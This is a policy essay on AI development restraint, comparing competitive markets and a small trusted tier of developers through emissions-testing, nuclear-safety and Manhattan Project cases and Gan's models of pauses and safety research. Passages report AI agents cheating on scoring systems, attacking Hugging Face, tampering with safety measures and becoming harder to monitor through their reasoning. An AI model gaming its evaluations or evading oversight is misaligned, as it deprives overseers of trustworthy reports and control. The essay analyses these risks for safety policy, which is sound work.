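Rivalry is most likely to reduce care when customers want the careless product. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines private stations that test cars' emissions in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, but the public breathes the pollution from dirty cars that do. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations couldn't compete on price. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the following year, and a regular customer could be worth thousands of dollars in repairs.

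Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. After they controlled for the type, age and mileage of the car and for the neighbourhood, each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Only 7% of cars failed, so with one more competitor nearby, a station passed slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect of each extra competitor shrank as their number grew and disappeared after the sixth.

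Several comparisons suggest that competition for customers caused the pattern. It did not appear at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. It was stronger for models whose results were easier to fake, and weak for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switched stations. New stations were the most lenient, which supports a closed tier, since it would keep newcomers out.

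The effect is small, however. The average station had 1.6 competitors nearby, and removing all of them would, by this estimate, lower its pass rate from 93% to about 92.9%. Earlier studies of an older type of test estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Stations further away also compete, so the estimate probably understates the effect of rivalry, but much of the cheating would presumably continue without it. Penalties were also rare. In 2010 the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, together roughly 1.5% of the stations.

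Car manufacturers show a similar pattern. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that used measurements from cars on the road and found more cheating on emissions where competition was fiercer. But a European antitrust case involved three German carmakers that had coordinated to limit the size of the tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left more room for luggage, but the cars used less fluid and emitted more nitrogen oxides. Members of an enforcer tier would talk to each other constantly, and they could agree to skip a safeguard as easily as to adopt one.

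Competition doesn't always have these effects, even when cheating is profitable. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small companies can avoid misconduct, for example if companies respond to newcomers by specialising. AI customers differ from drivers, since few of them want an agent that deletes another team's files. But they may prefer a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests, and a sole developer could refuse those requests without losing customers to a rival.

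### Nuclear plants that began to compete

Regulated utilities ran American nuclear plants for the first four decades and could generally recover their costs from customers. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked Bier, Joosten and colleagues to study the possible consequences.

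Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold and at those they kept, which removes industry-wide trends. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are uncommon.

The likely reason is that a shutdown now cost the owner money. Reactors are cheap to run, so in a competitive market every day of operation was profitable, and an accident that closed the plant would end those profits. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) warns that this incentive depends on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants. The incentive might also fail at a plant near the end of its life, which has few future profits to protect. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe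 directly, so the study relies on smaller incidents that presumably rise and fall with it.

The result is also less secure than it first appeared. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods for emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. *Comment* (Hausman, 2019) responded to their criticisms. Even Lei and Tsai's figures don't support the critics' fear that competition would damage safety.

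Davis and Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, note that most utilities had owned only one or two reactors, but after the sales three companies controlled over a third of the country's nuclear capacity. The industry became more concentrated while also becoming more competitive, so this isn't a comparison between a monopolist and a company with rivals. The clearest change was in who paid when a reactor stopped. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, finds that the effects of opening electricity markets on reliability varied widely between countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada, so competition alone evidently wasn't enough to improve reliability.

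### The Manhattan Project without a German rival

The United States began its atomic bomb programme largely because physicists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 an American intelligence team found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany was nowhere near building one. Germany surrendered the following May. Japan's atomic research was tiny, and the Soviet Union was years behind.

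The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Germany, its rival, surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the project's Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that the staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after the surrender. Political and military deadlines had replaced the rival as the reason to hurry. President Truman wanted to know whether the bomb worked before he began talks with Stalin at Potsdam, and the war with Japan was still going on. The project tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, the day before the talks began.

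Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left Los Alamos after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, explained in a 1985 essay why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped to end the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. Researchers at a sole AI developer could have the same curiosity and career worries.

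The project did not clearly become more careful either. Its most famous safety check, a calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, dates from 1942, when the physicists thought that Germany might be ahead. For the test in July 1945, the army had soldiers ready to evacuate people nearby, but it did not warn residents, and it moved nobody even though fallout reached inhabited ranches. Officials wanted to keep the bomb secret, and would have done so with or without a German programme.

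Los Alamos kept up dangerous habits after the war, even though the United States was the only nuclear power. In August 1945, days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, against the rules, when he dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core. The following May, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a metal shell around the same core when the screwdriver slipped. Both men died of radiation poisoning. The laboratory continued to do such experiments by hand until Slotin's accident, and then ran them by remote control.

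Bomb production did slow after the war. The United States had 9 bombs at the end of 1946 and 13 a year later, partly because many scientists had returned to universities and the reactors that made plutonium were deteriorating. The stockpile then grew to 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. This acceleration began before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, as relations between the two countries worsened. The pace seems to have depended more on hostility than on how close the rival was to having a bomb. Hostility's role here is similar to that of enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

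This is one case, and an unusual one, because the people in charge believed that more soldiers would die with every month of delay. But the leaders of an AI project without rivals might believe the same about patients its next system could cure.

### Who could penalise a sole developer

The owners of the banks Keeley studied and the reactors Hausman studied stood to lose future profits if something went wrong. Trusted enforcers would also have very large profits to lose, but making the threat of that loss credible is harder. The NRC can close an unsafe reactor because other plants will supply the electricity. If a sole developer's agents were the only defence against illegal agents elsewhere, shutting the developer down would leave the world without that defence, and the developer would know that. A government could still fine it or replace its managers.

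Liability has a similar weakness. In Choi and colleagues' model, a developer is careful enough only if its liability grows with the harm it could do. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Hausman notes that nuclear operators' limited liability already gives them too little reason to be safe. If the sole developer were a government project, taxpayers would cover any damages it paid.

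The remaining check is inspection, which needs to be strict and independent to do much good. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that American reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer safety incidents, even after controlling for many other differences. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen find in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that plants farther from the regulator's regional office have more incidents and staff less well trained for emergencies. These plants have resident inspectors who check them daily, much as embedded evaluators would at an AI company, so having inspectors on site doesn't seem to be enough.

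France is a closer match for a sole developer, because one company, EDF, runs all of the country's nuclear power reactors. Bizet, Bonev and Leveque, in *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, used records of reported incidents going back to 1978. They found that local monitoring made EDF follow the rules on reporting its own problems much more closely but had little or no direct effect on safety. Honest reports from an AI developer would still be valuable if somebody had the power to act on them.

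Governments that badly want a technology tend to weaken its inspectors. According to *Book Review*, a LessWrong post on the history of nuclear safety, the Atomic Energy Commission had a "dual mandate" from 1954 to support the nuclear industry and regulate it. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974 and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How the Trump Administration Is Reshaping Nuclear Oversight* describes how the US government has more recently given other departments more authority to speed up some nuclear projects outside the usual NRC process. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* warns that such developments have challenged the NRC's independence. A government that relied on a single AI developer for its security would have an even stronger motive to protect that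 developer from inspectors.

A tier of two members would be easier to discipline than a tier of one, since a regulator could suspend one member while the other kept policing outsiders. Each could also report the other's failures. But a suspended member would fall behind, and if releasing a system first was valuable enough, fear of falling behind could lead a member to hide problems that a sole developer would have had time to fix.

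## Whether added time would be used to make AI safer

If a tier holds outsiders back and its members slow down, the members have more time to prepare for each new level of capability, but they also run their existing systems for longer. If safety research makes no progress in the meantime, the delay increases the chance of a catastrophe.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's model, which produced the racing figures for different numbers of developers, separates the danger of having a capable AI from the danger of training a stronger one. An AI in use might act against its developer in any month, so that danger builds up over time. Training a stronger AI is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties, and that danger depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. During a pause, developers train nothing stronger, but the AIs they already have can still cause a catastrophe.

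Safety research reduces both dangers, because what researchers learn now also protects later models. In Gan's scenario, developers spend 5% of their computing power on safety research. A month of this research removes 8.3% of the hazard at every later level of capability, and a year removes about 64%.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what a short pause is worth. The reduction in cumulative hazard per month of pause is

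m × A − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of running the current systems for that month. When the takeoff begins, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 (equivalent to a 75% probability of catastrophe) and w is only 0.002. A month of waiting therefore saves about 0.117, or roughly 8% of the total.

If safety research produces nothing, m is zero and only w, the risk added by each month of delay, is left. Even developers under a common rule would then have no reason to slow down.

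Delay can also add risk if it comes too late. In Gan's model, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, and from about month 16 a pause does more harm than good, because it prolongs the use of very dangerous systems when little future hazard is left for new safety knowledge to reduce. A tier that waited to pause until its own systems seemed dangerous might therefore gain nothing. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continued after that, a late pause would be worth more because the safety knowledge gained would reduce more risk.

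### What developers do with the time

How much a year of delay helps depends on what developers do with their computing power. These are scenario figures, not forecasts:

| Use of up to 12 months of delay | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No delay | 75% |
| Slower research throughout, with 5% of computing power on safety | 47% |
| Early pause with research computing moved to safety, then half of all computing power back to research | 20% |
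| Pause at the start with research computing moved to safety, then research at its original pace | 15% |

The 47% figure is for the milder common rule, under which developers slow down but never stop. In the two pauses, developers switch the computing power they had been using for capability research to safety research, and learning goes about 2.2 times as fast. If they instead used all their computing power to serve customers during a pause, learning would slow to half its usual speed.

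More safety research without a slowdown achieves less. If every racing developer raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%. One reason is diminishing returns, since five times the computing power makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. The other is that safer systems make delay less valuable, so developers race harder. Better safety methods have the same effect. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but developers would speed up and bring it back to 66%.

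The source of the computing power for safety research also matters. Racing developers take it from their customers. According to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), it can come from capability research instead, which also slows progress at the frontier. Members of a trusted tier could accept that slowdown more easily than companies with close rivals.

These figures depend on an assumption about how productive safety research is, so they aren't evidence that it works. Gan set that productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share, would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's guess at what a system of outside risk assessments could achieve. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

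Gan also considers what happens if safety research is less productive than Gan guesses. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the industry's hazard below about 5% a month without delaying any level of capability by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months the schedule allows. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

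A longer lead leaves more room for safety research to be less productive than expected. By the same arithmetic, a tier that could delay for five years instead of one might meet the hazard limit with research only 22% as productive. This may be the best reason to want a long lead, since nobody knows how hard alignment will be.

### Whether a year or two is enough

Amodei thinks that people who called for a pause in 2023 couldn't say what they would do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were barely capable of deception, so trying to align them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current agents do misbehave in ways researchers can study, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

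This is a good reason to expect more from safety research now than in 2023, but it could also justify putting off a pause. If researchers learn more from the models of 2026 than they did from those of 2023, they may learn even more from the models of 2028. Gan tests this idea with a year-long pause. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, the best time to pause is still at the beginning. The best time moves to month 9 only if half of what researchers learn early also stops being useful for later models. Waiting until then leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%, a small gain.

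In his second essay, Amodei rejects a full pause and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risks this small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he describes, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but doubts that good practice and moderate caution will be enough later.

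The delays currently proposed are much shorter than either side wants. Lifland's team modelled Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. The team estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company maintained it throughout the takeoff. Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training a model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

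### Who would do the research

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, argues that how much time alignment needs depends on who does the work. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so if the problem is hard, relying on them alone would require a very long delay. Some people would rather use a pause to make humans more intelligent and leave alignment to those enhanced humans, which Carlsmith expects would take more than a decade.

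Carlsmith thinks countries could probably enforce a pause for a few years by controlling chips, but not for decades, because better algorithms would let hidden projects do more and more with the chips they had. In so few years, AI systems would have to do most of the safety research, so whoever enforces the pause would have to leave researchers enough computing power and agents capable enough to help them.

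Carlsmith considers AI systems that do research the most promising option, because it seems plausible that developers can make them both safe and effective. Simulating human brains on computers would also avoid the slowness of biology, but by one estimate fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and Carlsmith expects it to take longer even with help from AI. If developers succeed with AI researchers, a year of delay could allow much more safety research than humans could do in that time. Lifland is less hopeful, and calls the companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous".

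Current agents sometimes cheat, which is one reason to doubt that added time would make AI safer. An agent doing safety research needs a measure of success, such as how rarely a model deceives its users, and it might tamper with the measure instead of improving the model. OpenAI's agents were trying to fool a scoring system when they attacked Hugging Face, and even the most honest agent in Gray Swan's tests cheated occasionally. People can catch such tampering by measuring the result again themselves. They would find it harder to notice bad advice from an agent about which problems matter or whether a method will still work in a more capable system.

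If AI agents can produce and test ideas quickly but people still have to judge them, people become the bottleneck. More time would help with that, while more chips wouldn't help much. This supports slowing down, provided people use the added time to evaluate ideas and the agents don't just add to the backlog.

Overseeing the agents could also become harder. Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to catch an agent that plans to cheat, but some training methods make that reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to establish a taboo against these methods, but it may not last.

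Gan's main scenario assumes that safety knowledge keeps its value as models improve, but researchers would lose a method they now rely on if the taboo failed. If half of all safety knowledge lost its value over the takeoff, a year-long pause at the start would leave a risk of about 31% instead of 15%. A tier might protect the method better than a market does, because a few members could agree not to use such training and check each other's compliance.

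### What restraint can achieve and how it can backfire

Carlsmith also asks how much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Even if nobody cheats, people go on dying during the delay of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and humanity stays exposed to other threats such as engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. On these figures, a year of delay would need to lower the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

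In Gan's scenario, even the least effective use of a year lowers the risk by 28 points, so the delay would still be worthwhile if the true benefit were a twentieth of that. But the benefit of each further year will probably shrink once researchers have solved the easier problems. Carlsmith therefore warns against requiring something like a formal proof of safety before development continues. MAGIC would apply a standard close to that.

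Carlsmith prefers repeated checks to a single long pause. At each new level of capability, developers would have to show that the next step is safe enough. Within one country, a government regulator can do the checking. Checking is harder between rival countries, because inspectors who can judge a safety case may also learn how the system works. If the United States and China were both members of a tier, American officials would expect their secrets to reach China and perhaps, from there, a hidden project that was still racing. Such a leak would shorten the pause that the inspections were meant to support.

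Restraint can also concentrate power, which is the danger that worries Carlsmith most. In an enforcer tier, the organisations that decide who may develop AI also develop it themselves, whereas an aviation regulator can ground aircraft without building any. Carlsmith is particularly concerned about a single project, or a single country that uses military superiority to enforce the rules, and a tier could easily take either form. Democracies could also lose their lead to authoritarian governments that don't slow down, and a badly run slowdown might cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

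### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Carlsmith mentions that a pause could also do harm if unused progress builds up and then arrives faster than society can adapt. This buildup is easiest to calculate for computing power. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training stronger models, so developers would have four times as much after a year-long pause.

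The extra chips can make the return to development safer. A developer that had spent half its computing power on research could resume its old pace with an eighth of the new total and use much of the rest for safety. But it could also spend half of the new total on research and move about twice as fast as before. This is probably the main reason the two pauses in the table differ, ending at 15% and 20%, although the riskier one also starts six weeks later. To get the full benefit of a pause, members would need to limit the speed of development after it ends.

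Accumulating chips also make a pause harder to police. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leading country and a rival six months behind when both pause. If the rival cheats on the first day, it takes 12 months to catch up, because it can no longer learn from new work at the frontier. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. By then the leader has about half as long to notice and respond, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed.

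In Gan's example, the two countries can deter each other from cheating until about month 19. After that, the monitoring needed would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. If they also verify that both are doing the same safety research, the agreement can last until month 25, because each has more to lose from breaking it. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 32. These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years.

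If the trusted enforcers controlled the supply of chips, they could slow AI development by keeping everyone's stock of chips from growing, including their own. They would then have fewer chips for safety research and would have to give up the revenue from serving more customers.

### Safety research inside and outside a closed tier

Trusted enforcers could learn faster by pooling what they know. If one found that a training method made its agents deceptive, the others could avoid it without repeating the experiment. They could also lend each other computing power for large safety tests. Competing companies have less reason to do either, since a safety result may reveal how a system works.

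Pooled computing power may be the less valuable of the two, because in Gan's model each increase in computing power for safety research helps less than the last. There would also be less variety if every member followed the same plan, a drawback that Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged in their design for a single consortium.

Outsiders would lose more. They could still study small open models, but without the advanced agents that members could use as researchers. They also could not check whether a method that works on a small model works on a member's strongest agent. If people remain the bottleneck in judging safety research, restricting agents to members would waste some of the best judges unless they went to work for a member.

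Outside criticism would be weaker too. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages on the risks of its models, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators can look for what a company leaves out, but there are few of them. Today, outside researchers can also run their own tests on the models that companies sell. If members stopped selling access to agents, almost everything the public knew about those agents would come from the members or the evaluators they had let in.

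Secrecy about safety methods would also be dangerous if exclusion failed. Gan calculates that a two-year pause by both countries would cut the risk to 7% if neither posed a danger after the first finished the takeoff. If the follower instead completed its own takeoff, using its own slower safety research, the risk would be 79%. An outsider that evaded a tier's restrictions could be in the same position as the follower, building dangerous agents without the safety methods that members had spent years developing.

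Members could reduce this danger by publishing their safety methods while keeping their capability research secret. Publishing some methods would reveal too much about the systems they protect, but Carlsmith thinks this problem is more manageable for safety research than for the details that inspectors need. Members could also invite outside researchers to work with the strongest agents on their premises, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. That would restore some of the lost variety and criticism, but each visitor could leak the secrets that keep outsiders behind.
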